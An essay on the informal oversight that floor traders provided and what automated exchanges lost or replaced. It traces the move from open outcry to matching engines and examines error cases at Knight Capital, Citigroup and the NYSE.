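# Informal oversight lost when people leave automated decision processes: lessons from the end of the trading floor

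## How trading left the floor, and what informal oversight means

A financial exchange is a marketplace for shares, bonds or futures (contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date). For most of the history of exchanges, traders stood together on a floor, or in a stepped ring called a pit, and dealt by voice and hand signal, a method known as open outcry. On almost every large exchange today, a computer called the matching engine pairs buy and sell orders. It follows fixed rules, usually filling the order with the best price first and, when prices are equal, the one that arrived earliest.

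Some people on the trading floor carried out customers' orders and others traded for their own profit. While doing these jobs, they could also query an odd instruction, notice a neighbour cheating or hold back when a price looked wrong, often without a rule requiring it. The exchanges that automated set out to replace the jobs, which raises the question of whether anything replaced these informal checks. The same question arises whenever an organisation hands a process to software, including now, as AI systems take over work that people used to do together. Trading is a good case to study because the change took place over decades and in public, and regulators collected figures on it.

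### One order, three routes

*Chicago Futures Market* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, traces how a customer's order to sell, say, wheat futures became a trade. The customer called a brokerage firm, where somebody wrote and time-stamped an office ticket. The firm sent the order by telephone, teletype or electronic link to its booth on the trading floor. A clerk there wrote and stamped a second ticket, then gave it to a runner or flashed the order by hand signal to a floor broker's assistant. The floor broker, who carried out customers' orders, shouted and signalled the offer to the pit. When somebody accepted, the two confirmed the trade and the broker wrote it on the ticket, which went back to the booth for a last stamp. The clearinghouse, which settles trades, later compared the buyer's report with the seller's. If the reports disagreed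 about the price or the number of contracts, the firms on either side had to resolve the difference.

So about four people handled the order before traders in the pit heard it, and the pit for a busy contract held hundreds more. The number varied. In Penn State's *NYMEX Order Flow*, a course page on the New York Mercantile Exchange, the same clerk takes the phone call and walks the ticket to the broker. Any of these people could have asked whether the customer meant it, but GAO lists different duties at these steps: writing the ticket, stamping it, and filling the order according to the rules and the customer's instructions. Nor could a broker simply sit on an order. Delaying one to benefit another member was an offence called cuffing, an abuse of the little discretion a broker had to hesitate and phone back.

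At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the order would have gone to the specialist in that share, the member obliged to keep trading in it orderly. All trading in a given share took place at a single post, where its specialist stood. *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993) describes two ways an order could get there. For a large order, a firm's trading desk phoned its booth at the edge of the floor, and the booth paged a floor broker, who took the details from a telephone on the floor and walked to the post. The broker then either left the order with the specialist or joined the crowd of other brokers and traded in person. Smaller orders came down a data line called SuperDot and appeared on the specialist's screen. In 1992 SuperDot carried about 75 per cent of orders but only 28 per cent of the shares traded.

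Orders sent by wire bypassed the booth clerk and the walking broker but still went through the specialist. An order to sell at the going price waited on the screen until the specialist matched it with a standing order or a broker in the crowd, or bought the shares himself. Hasbrouck and colleagues write that orders were "almost never executed automatically", except for odd lots and small orders that the specialist had already held for more than half an hour. A Floor Official also had to approve any trade priced a dollar or more away from the last sale, or two dollars or more for shares at $20 and above.

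*Libra* (2019) and *Bounded Temporal Fairness for FIFO Financial Markets* (2019), two computer-science papers on exchange design, describe how an electronic exchange handles an order. The order travels through a broker's system, or straight from the trader, to the exchange's gateways, which are computers close to the matching engine. The gateways drop invalid orders and forward the others. The engine pairs the order with orders on the other side of the order book and keeps any unfilled remainder on the book. The exchange's data feed then broadcasts the new state of the market to everyone. According to the *CME Globex Reference Guide*, all this happens "with millisecond precision" on Globex, the electronic platform of CME Group, which now owns the big Chicago futures exchanges.

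Nobody between the two ends of that trade has to look at it. An engineered safeguard, meaning a check that somebody wrote into software or rules beforehand, can stop the order. CME Group's *Market Integrity Controls* lists several: price limits and bands, a cap on the rate of messages, automatic disconnection of a session that exceeds a threshold, and Velocity Logic, which suspends a market if a trade takes place outside a set range within a set time. Brokers can add their own. FIA (2025), a trade association for the futures industry, reports that every customer account on Globex can have a position limit, a ceiling on how much the customer can hold, which the system enforces.

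These are real stopping points, and some are surely more dependable than a tired clerk. But each one tests for something a person anticipated and set a numerical limit on. An order within all the limits goes through, however strange it would have looked to a floor broker. People also can't go back to reading orders one by one, because there are too many messages. Basar (2026), in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*, reports that the NYSE has now processed more than a trillion messages in a single day for the third time. Even spread evenly over twenty-four hours, that would be more than eleven million a second.

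### How the floors emptied

London's futures pits were the first major ones to lose out to electronic trading. In 1990 the Deutsche Terminbörse, an all-electronic exchange in Germany, began trading futures on ten-year German government bonds, known as Bunds, in competition with open outcry at the London International Financial Futures Exchange. By April 1998 the German exchange had 81 per cent of the Bund market, according to *Is Sound Just Noise?*, a 2001 study of Chicago's bond pit by Coval and Shumway. The change was faster in France. The Paris futures exchange, Matif, opened electronic trading alongside its pits in the summer of 1998, and by the end of that summer all its trading in short-term interest rate futures had moved to screens.

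London's stock market made the change in two stages. They are described in Foresight's *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a review that Daniel Beunza and three other academics wrote for the UK government in 2011. After the reforms of 1986, known as Big Bang, the London Stock Exchange moved its dealers to a network of screens and telephones. The screens showed quotes, but people still made most of the deals by talking to each other. In 1997, two years after a small rival called Tradepoint had introduced the idea to London, the exchange brought in SETS, an electronic order book that matched orders automatically. Anything that depended on traders standing within sight of each other was therefore at risk in London from 1986, eleven years before anything that needed only a person to agree to the trade.

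In the United States, the decisive push to move share trading off the floor came from the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Regulation NMS of 2005 contained a provision, Rule 611, against trade-throughs. SEC's *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026) defines a trade-through as executing an order at a price worse than a protected quotation displayed at another trading venue. A quotation was protected only if outsiders could trade against it immediately and automatically, and Foresight gives the permitted reaction time as one second. The rule therefore did not protect a price that a specialist had to confirm by hand.

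The NYSE's average order then took over ten seconds. In a filing printed in the Federal Register (2013), the exchange describes what followed. In March 2006 the SEC approved a "Hybrid Market" with far more automatic execution, which until then had accounted for about 11 per cent of volume. In 2008 the exchange replaced its specialists with designated market makers, who have similar duties but no longer get an advance look at incoming orders. By 2009 the average order took less than a second, the average trade had shrunk from 724 shares to 268, and the NYSE's share of trading in the companies it lists had fallen from 79.1 per cent to 25.1 per cent. Foresight links the smaller trades to programs that slice a large order into small pieces. Slicing also affects oversight, because somebody watching the trades might never see the whole order.

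In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, arguing that it had added cost and complexity to markets that are now competitive and automated anyway. The rule was still in place in October, when *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), in an investors' newsletter, reported that a senior SEC official expected it to end in the first quarter of 2027. The proposal would not bring specialists back.

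Floor trading lasted longest in Chicago. CME Group closed nearly all its futures pits, in Chicago and New York, in the summer of 2015, though options (contracts that give the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell) continued to trade by open outcry. Former floor traders' recollections, which Morrison (2015) gathered for FIA's magazine, leave little doubt that competition forced the change. Madeline Boyd, who sat on the New York Mercantile Exchange's executive committee, remembers that the exchange's main rival was gaining market share daily and that the board felt it had no choice.

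The NYSE still has a floor, where brokers and designated market makers work alongside the matching engine. Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) puts the number of floor brokers at a few hundred just before the pandemic, down from about 2,000 a few decades earlier, with about 80 per cent of volume already electronic. The exchange closed the floor in March 2020, traded entirely electronically for two months, and reopened it that May. The floor was still in use in November 2026, when the NYSE issued its 19 November morning advisory "direct from the trading floor" (NYSE, 2026) and promoted broadcasts from the floor on its website. Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, has also kept a floor, and Traders Magazine's *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience* (2026) announces a new centre for visitors. These 2026 sources are publicity,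 and they show that people still work on the floors but not how much of the trading those people do.

### Why automation won

Cost is the usual explanation for why trading left the floor, and probably the best one. Foresight, which is on the whole critical of automation, names narrower spreads as automation's most important benefit. The spread is the gap between the best price at which one can buy and the best at which one can sell, so a customer who buys and immediately sells loses that amount. Coval and Shumway cite a comparison of the two Bund markets that found spreads generally lower on the German screens than in the London pits. But automated trading was not cheaper everywhere. *Automated Versus Floor Trading*, a study from November 2000, compared shares of similar firms on the automated Paris exchange and on the NYSE floor. It found that trading cost 14 basis points, or 0.14 per cent,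 more in Paris after adjusting for several differences between the markets. The NYSE, the largest floor in the world, was therefore not obviously losing on price when Regulation NMS arrived five years later.

Access also mattered, because traders on the floor had the best view of the market. In *The Commodity Exchange Monopoly*, Markham (1991) complained that US law sent every futures order to the floor, where traders had a "time and place advantage" over everyone outside. He called the arrangement a statutory monopoly that harmed the public. With an electronic order book, anyone with a connection could trade directly.

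The floor's trade records were also imprecise. From 1986 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, required exchanges to establish the time of each trade to within a minute. GAO pointed out that many trades at different prices can fit into a minute, which made it hard to show that a broker had given a customer the wrong price. A dishonest trader could also falsify the cards. After prosecutors indicted traders in Chicago's pits, GAO's *Futures Markets*, a second report from 1989, concluded that independent, precise and complete timing would have exposed most of the types of abuse in the indictments. Seven years later, GAO's *Audit Trail Standards* still listed manual record-keeping among the four systems that US futures exchanges used. A matching engine timestamps everything automatically. Automation therefore added oversight of trade timing, and any account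 of what was lost when trading left the floor has to subtract that gain first.

The last motive was distrust, which Foresight traces to two SEC studies. In the first, from 1963, the commission judged that a loose network of dealers on telephones was too hard to supervise. In the second, from 1971, it hoped that competition would break the intermediaries' "monopoly power". The same year, the economist Fischer Black proposed replacing the NYSE's specialists with a central computer. Later events gave sceptics more grounds for distrust. In 1994 two researchers found that dealers on Nasdaq, the NYSE's rival, avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads wide, and in 2003 the NYSE fined five specialist firms for trading at customers' expense. *Where do electronic markets come from?* (Castelle, Millo and colleagues, 2016) argues that such political pressure and the new technology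 worked together, and that neither would explain the outcome alone.

That history may help explain why so few people listed the functions the floor served. A regulator who sees intermediaries mainly as people who take a fee on each trade, often with good reason, is unlikely to ask what else they do.

### Formal and informal oversight

Formal oversight is the set of checks that a rule, contract or design document assigns to somebody or something. On the trading floor, these included the time stamps on order tickets and the clearinghouse's comparison of the two sides of a trade. An informal oversight function is a check or stabilising effect that people supply in the course of their work, though no rule or design document assigns it to them. For example, a booth clerk performs an informal oversight function by calling a customer back when an order ticket looks wrong.

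A formal check can rely on human judgement, as it did when a Floor Official had to approve a trade far from the last price. The same behaviour can also be formal in one market and informal in another. An NYSE specialist who bought shares in a falling market was doing what the job required. GAO notes that the traders in Chicago's pits who dealt for themselves had no obligation to steady prices or to take the other side of a trade when others would not. If they did either anyway, that was informal, and its loss would not have shown up in any rulebook.

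The two kinds of oversight often worked in sequence. GAO describes a case from the Chicago Board of Trade in which three members arranged trades among themselves on customers' orders. In one trade, a broker with an order to sell corn futures for 160,000 bushels sold them to a friend below the market price, and the customer lost exactly what the friend gained. The exchange's investigators began looking into the trading because other members had complained. They then reconstructed the trades and disciplined all three members in 1985.

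The duties described in the NYSE's 2013 filing fall in a grey area. The exchange wanted to add to its rules several things that specialists had always done and designated market makers still did: keeping order in the crowd at the post, putting brokers who wanted to buy in touch with brokers who wanted to sell, helping to fix errors, and looking into questionable trades, sometimes on their own initiative. Until then, these duties had appeared only in a manual for Floor Officials. According to the Federal Register notice, the SEC had rejected an earlier version in 2012 that would have let market makers see details of individual orders and pass them on to brokers. Among other objections, the SEC said that nobody had explained how this would serve the floor's legitimate functions. It was still hard to specify in writing what people needed for work they had been doing for decades.

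Two older ideas help explain why designers of automated systems can miss informal oversight. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words, such as recognising a face. A designer who asks a floor broker what makes an order look wrong will therefore get only part of the answer. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term latent function for an effect of a practice that the people involved neither intend nor recognise. These effects are even harder for a designer to discover, because nobody thinks to mention them.

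### Four questions to ask of each function

It is easy to draw up a list of fine things that people on trading floors did. To find out whether losing them mattered, one has to ask of each:

1. What did people actually do, and who saw them do it?
2. What did it prevent, and how often?
3. What replaced it when they left, if anything did?
4. Did results get worse afterwards?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A check may have been real but prevented very little. A safeguard may imitate the person it replaced poorly and still do better because it operates without breaks. Results may also improve for reasons unrelated to the check, so that a larger gain hides the loss. The last question matters most and has the least evidence.

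The evidence on the first is plentiful, but most of it comes from people with something at stake. In Morrison's article, Larry Shover, who started trading in 1983, remembers the floor as a place where traders told the truth and policed themselves. GAO wrote about Chicago's pits of the same decade because the FBI had sent undercover agents into them. Floor members also had money at stake, because they owned or rented seats (exchange memberships). Coval and Shumway report that seat prices at the Chicago Board of Trade fell 30 per cent in the week after an electronic competitor applied for a licence in 1997, and by more than half within about a year.

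Claims by exchanges deserve the same caution. When the NYSE closed its floor in 2020, its own researchers found that spreads had widened. But they compared the weeks of the market crash before the closure with the weeks of recovery after it, so much besides the floor had changed. The Congressional Research Service cites this finding alongside an academic study by Hu and Murphy of the auction that sets each day's closing prices. They found that the exchange's advance indications of those prices became more accurate with the floor shut. Scholars with no stake of their own can still rely on people who have one. Part of Foresight's case rests on interviews that Beunza conducted at the NYSE in 2009 with people who warned him about the decline of their own trade. The supporters of automation also included firms that were selling it.

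The testimony still has value. Floor traders were the only people who could see much of what happened there, and they sometimes speak against their own side. Lee Stern, who spent fifty years in the pits of the Chicago Board of Trade, told Morrison that he now makes larger trades on a screen than he ever did on the floor.

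## Catching mistaken orders and trades

Catching mistakes is probably the easiest of the floor's informal functions to study, because mistaken trades cost money and people tend to record them. When the sum is large enough, a regulator publishes an account of what happened.

### How a floor caught errors

Before an order reached the pit, a customer could ask for something they didn't mean, or a clerk could write 100 contracts instead of 10. The protection against this was somebody who knew the customer, thought the order looked odd and phoned back. It is hard to know how often that happened. The Chicago Board of Trade wrote its *Response to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms* (1987) a month after the stock market crash of October 1987, to show how well its markets had coped. The *Response* describes an order's path from the branch office to the pit, including the identification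 number, time stamps and hand signals, but mentions no step at which anyone asks whether the order makes sense. An informal check would be unlikely to appear in such a document. But without a count of those phone calls, the claim that brokers regularly caught strange orders rests on the brokers' word and on its own plausibility.

The pit had a more visible check. *Open outcry and electronic trading in futures exchanges* (Tsang, 2010), a Bank of Canada article first published in 1999, describes how the buyer and seller agreed on a price, confirmed the trade aloud and recorded it on a time-stamped card. Both then reported the details to the exchange, which videotaped the process in case of a dispute. The spoken confirmation gave each of them a chance to notice a misheard number while it still cost nothing to correct. On the Chicago Board of Trade's cards, traders wrote the quantity, commodity,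 delivery month, price, the firm on the other side, the other broker's initials and a letter for the half hour. The clearinghouse finished comparing the two sides' records by eight o'clock each evening.

If the records disagreed, traders called it an out-trade. *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges* (Sarkar and Tozzi, 1998) defines out-trades as cases in which floor traders mistakenly report the same trade differently. Comparing the records exposed these errors because two people had written down the same trade separately. It could not expose an error made before the trade. If a clerk had written 100 instead of 10, both traders recorded 100 and their cards agreed.

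GAO's *Clearance and Settlement*, a study of how markets processed trades during the 1987 crash, reports how often share trades failed to match, but gives no such rates for the futures pits. On a normal day, about 1.5 per cent of trades at the NYSE did not match. On 19 October 1987, the day of the crash, the rate rose to 3.4 per cent. Some of these mismatches occurred because firms could not enter their data fast enough, so the figures overstate how often people on the floor misheard each other. NYSE members resolved more than 140,000 unmatched trades that week, by hand and on paper, and had to change their working hours to do it. Until they had finished, neither side of an unmatched trade could be sure that the trade would stand at the agreed price.

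Software also caused errors that week. GAO reports that the companies supplying prices to the options clearinghouse used software that dropped the first digit of any three-digit price, so an option trading at $152 appeared at $52. Clearinghouse staff corrected thousands of these price reports by hand over three evenings.

The NYSE also had Floor Officials, who had to approve trades priced a dollar or two away from the last sale. This was a formal check with a numerical threshold, much like the later electronic limits. But a Floor Official could walk over and ask why the price had moved. If there was news about the company, an unusual price might well be correct.

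### What an electronic order meets instead

Sarkar and Tozzi write that out-trades "cannot occur" on an electronic exchange. The matching engine makes one record of each trade and gives it to both sides, which eliminates mismatched records and the work of resolving them. The remaining mistakes, they write, were those people made when typing orders. Tsang listed the need for computerised checks against typing mistakes as one of the obstacles to electronic trading, along with doubts about whether the systems would keep running at high volumes.

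The broker is now responsible for the first of those checks. In the United States, this responsibility comes from the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Until then, some brokers gave customers what the industry called naked access. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) says these customers traded under a broker's sponsorship without using the broker's technology or compliance screens. An order could therefore reach a US exchange before any person or program at the broker had checked it.

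The rule requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that check orders before they go out. One set must block orders that would put a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital limit. Another must block orders that exceed limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule requires "appropriate" limits but gives no figures, so each broker decides what is appropriate for its business.

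The exchange makes the second check with a price collar, which is a range around a reference price, such as that of a recent trade. It rejects orders priced outside the range. Suppose the reference price is $50 and the collar is 5 per cent, so the range is $47.50 to $52.50. If a trader means to offer shares at $49 but types $40, the exchange rejects the order. Without the collar, the order would sell first to whoever was bidding close to $50. If it was large enough, it would then sell at lower and lower bids until it reached $40.

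Now suppose the trader types the right price, $49, but enters 100,000 shares instead of 1,000. The collar lets the order through because the price is right. The trader has sold 99,000 shares too many, and if buying them back costs $1 a share more than they sold for, the mistake costs $99,000.

A limit on size might have stopped the order, but 100,000 shares could be an ordinary order for a pension fund, so the broker would need a lower limit for smaller customers. A credit ceiling could also work, since the order was worth $4.9 million at $49 a share and a customer with a $1 million ceiling could not have sent it. With either limit, the broker would be writing down in advance part of what a clerk knew about the customer. Other things a clerk might know, such as that the customer had called an hour earlier to talk about buying, are much harder to turn into a limit.

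Collars can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, the exchange NYSE Arca applied them to the auctions that restart trading after a pause. The SEC later brought a case against the NYSE and two affiliated exchanges, including Arca. According to a summary of the case by the law firm Shearman, the SEC alleged that the collars left buyers and sellers out of balance and so led to further pauses.

The last safeguard works after the trade. Under their clearly-erroneous rules, exchanges can cancel a trade whose terms were obviously wrong, which mostly means a price too far from a reference price. They cancelled many of the most extreme trades made on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee found that doubt about which trades the exchanges would cancel added to traders' uncertainty, and that uncertain traders tend to withdraw or sell. They had reason to be cautious,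 because someone who buys at an absurdly low price and resells a minute later is left owing shares they no longer have if the exchange cancels only the purchase.

The committee therefore welcomed new rules that made the dividing line clearer. Clear rules are meant to leave less room for judgement, so the trader who sold 100,000 shares at $49 can expect little help. The committee did want human judgement elsewhere, and doubted that regulators should ever allow programs for large orders to sell at prices dramatically below the market "without a pause for human review".

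### Knight Capital, August 2012

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight Capital for about a year when the firm lost more than $460 million from one morning's trading. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

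Knight had a program called a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new router code for a NYSE programme for small investors' orders. A technician failed to install it on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code used the same switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On the server without the new code, orders for the NYSE programme therefore started Power Peg, which could no longer stop sending small orders once a customer's order had been filled.

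On 1 August, 212 small customer orders went to that server. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

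At about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the episode if it had made the messages part of its monitoring, or if a second person had checked the installation.

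Knight's automatic limits also failed to stop the orders. The firm did not allow an order's price to be more than 9.5 per cent away from the market, but this cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were. The cap might not have helped much anyway, because a small order at the market price looks normal, and the problem was that there were millions of them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could stop an order.

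Senior staff did notice a large position building up in that account when the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so they had to know them by heart, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected shares from several sources, which made it hard to tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

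A floor broker with a ticket to buy 500 shares stopped when he had bought 500 shares. Nobody would think to list this check, because it is part of understanding what an order is. A broker who kept buying could not have made 1,500 trades a second, so others would have had time to step in. As an equivalent, the SEC suggested a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, records that Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

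### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had far more working safeguards than Knight, and they stopped most of a very large mistake. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the incident almost minute by minute.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, meaning many shares in one instruction. One of the basket-building tools was not working, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system and entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, which made the basket worth $444 billion.

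The trader did check the total. But the system had lost its feed of index prices and used minus one as the price instead, so the field the trader looked at showed minus 58,000,000, the number expected for a sale of $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest concerned soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One of the soft blocks was a $100 million limit on the value of a whole basket. It was the right test for this mistake, but its message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" was the firm's term for the basket's total value. A last box then showed the correct value of what remained of the basket, about $196 billion, and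 the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refuses orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspends the remaining orders | 42 | $24.6 billion |

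The automatic controls stopped about 94 per cent of the basket by value, but the remainder was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. The trading program greatly limited the damage by spreading its sales over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the order was cancelled. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

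Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. The firm had also loosened a control that suspends trading in a share after a large price move, raising the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020. It did not review the new threshold until after the accident.

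Citigroup also had people whose job was to watch for this. The desk that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and were calling other trading desks and reading the newswires to find out why prices were dropping. A third team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

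The trader who had started the sale also stopped it. At 9:07 the trader checked the desk's overall risk on a screen, expecting to see a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices. The screen showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and it was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm about £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' soundness, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

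It is hard to imagine a floor broker accepting an order for $444 billion over the telephone, but a person was in charge of this order too, and clicked OK when the last box showed an absurd total. Someone who has just seen the number they expected can easily miss an error in the next one.

### The New York Stock Exchange, January 2023

The mistake of 24 January 2023 was in how the NYSE opened trading, not in an order. Each morning at 9:30 the exchange holds an opening auction in every share it lists, which gathers the waiting orders and sets a single starting price. That day it skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities, and its staff did not know.

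The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces the failure to the evening before, when staff turned on the exchange's backup system for maintenance. Afterwards they tried to shut it down but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. At about 11 p.m. an automatic check on the backup failed, partly because the maintenance was unfinished and partly because the backup was still running. Staff knew only about the unfinished maintenance, and they marked the check as resolved without investigating fully or asking a supervisor.

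During the night the backup sent out empty quotes, with a price and quantity of zero, for the 2,824 securities. The main system treated any quote from the exchange as evidence that the day's auction had already taken place. Staff realised that both systems were on, and at 1:48 a.m. they shut down the backup and restarted the main one. But the main system then collected the same false information from a data feed. By about 3:33 a.m. staff believed they had fixed everything.

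At 9:30 the exchange went straight to ordinary trading in those securities. Its systems cancelled the auction-only orders, and the first trades came from whatever orders were left. Some were at prices far from those elsewhere. Since the first trade of the day normally sets the market-wide price bands, the bands for 84 securities were also badly off, and trading in them paused almost at once. One company's share price swung by more than 27 per cent within milliseconds.

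Staff looked into the pauses and confirmed that the quotes had met the conditions for a pause, but they did not find out why the bands were in the wrong place. At 9:48 the exchange published an update that read "STATUS: NORMAL". Two minutes later someone from the SEC called, and the exchange attributed the pauses to how a client had been quoting. Staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09. At 10:53 they were still working out how many were missing.

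The exchange's staff had monitored whether each security was open, and all of them were, but the staff had no procedure for checking that its opening auction had happened. A specialist who handled each stock by hand would have found it hard to skip an opening without noticing. The NYSE still had designated market makers in 2023, and they helped to hold the successful auctions that restarted trading in the 84 paused securities. The SEC's account does not record anyone on the floor raising the alarm beforehand.

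The NYSE broke more than 4,000 trades and paid member firms over $5.77 million for their losses. According to its statement, reproduced in Markets Media (2023), it was still processing cancellations the next day. It also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant to keep them out of the day's record of high and low prices. It gave the root cause as "a manual error". The SEC imposed a $9 million penalty. The NYSE has since started checking that each auction has taken place, and a second person must approve any decision to mark a failed check as resolved.

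### What software catches and what it misses

Software is better than people at keeping the two sides of a trade consistent. It is also better at stopping a single order that breaks a fixed limit on price, size or credit, provided that someone has set a sensible limit that no one can override. Citigroup's hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of orders on a public holiday after a trader had clicked past every warning.

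Automated checks work less well when each order is acceptable but the total is not, as at Knight, or when the information they rely on is missing or wrong. Citigroup's basket limit had no price to use, and the NYSE's price bands were calculated from bad trades. Bad information misleads people too. An order that stays within every limit but isn't what the customer wanted will normally go through unless somebody knows the customer well enough to question it.

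Firms can fix most of these gaps once somebody has thought of them, but they tend to notice each one only after an accident. In October 2011, ten months before the router went wrong, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Having people watch the software is only a partial answer. The trader at Citigroup caught the mistake because he or she had a definite idea of what the risk screen should show, while the monitoring desks had hundreds of alerts and no clear idea of what to expect. A floor broker knew what to expect with every order, since filling it meant knowing what it was for. Still, these are cases in which the safeguards failed badly enough for a regulator to write them up. Enforcement orders don't include the mistakes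 that a limit or a monitoring desk stopped in time, and the exchange's records similarly didn't include the broker's phone calls.

The size of the errors has probably changed more than their number. The floor produced mismatches every day, and people sorted them out by the next morning or within the week. Electronic exchanges have almost no such mismatches, but one uncopied file can now cost $460 million. Nobody has added up both kinds of loss on the same basis, so it is unclear which system's mistakes cost more overall.

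## Reading the crowd for signs of trouble

A broker who knew a customer could tell when an order looked wrong. Traders in a pit also watched each other, and used what they saw and heard to guess where the market was heading. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes these signs in *Humming the Wedding March*, an essay that draws on his visits to the Chicago Board of Trade in 1999 and 2000. Traders noticed when a broker who worked for a big, predictable customer arrived in the pit. They watched for fidgeting, which suggested fear, and listened for a voice going from "controlled loud" to "panic loud". In the last seconds of the day, a friendly broker might show with a small hand movement whether he had more to buy or to sell for his customers.

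Reading the crowd served partly as an early warning system that nobody had designed. It also let traders profit from what they learned about customers' orders, and that loss is less regrettable. The signs could also mislead. On his 1999 visit, MacKenzie heard a huge roar from the Treasury bond pit. When he hurried over, he found a trader using the lid of a plastic tub as a frisbee.

### Why it matters who is trading

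Anyone who offers to buy and sell at stated prices risks trading with somebody who knows more. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and it affects the spread between the two prices. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study of the NYSE floor, cites a 1985 paper by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom for the standard account of the problem.

Suppose a share is worth either $101 or $99, with equal odds, and a fraction m of traders know which. Those traders buy if it is worth $101 and sell if it is worth $99. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell. If m is 0.2, then 20 traders in every 100 know the value. When the share is worth $101, those 20 buy and so do half of the other 80, which makes 60 buyers. When it is worth $99, there are only 40 buyers. A dealer approached by a buyer should therefore think it 60 per cent likely that the share is worth $101, which makes its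 expected value $100.20.

At that price the dealer breaks even. If the share is worth $101, the dealer loses 80 cents on each of 60 sales, or $48. If it is worth $99, the dealer gains $1.20 on each of 40 sales, also $48. By the same reasoning, the dealer breaks even when buying at $99.80, so the spread is $0.40. In general, the dealer breaks even by selling at 100 + m dollars and buying at 100 − m, a spread of 2m dollars.

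Now suppose the dealer recognises the broker and knows that he usually buys for an index fund, which has to hold the share whatever its prospects. If that lowers the dealer's estimate of m to 0.05, the spread falls to $0.10, and a customer buying 10,000 shares pays $1,500 less.

Recognition can also work against a customer. If another broker's clients tend to be well informed, the dealer might put m at 0.35 and charge a spread of $0.70. If each broker brings half the trades, the average spread is $0.40, the same as if the dealer could not tell the brokers apart. In this example, knowing who is trading mostly moves the cost from one customer to another. The market as a whole gains only if the lower price brings in extra trades. For example, someone willing to pay up to $100.10 would stay away at $100.20 but buy at $100.05.

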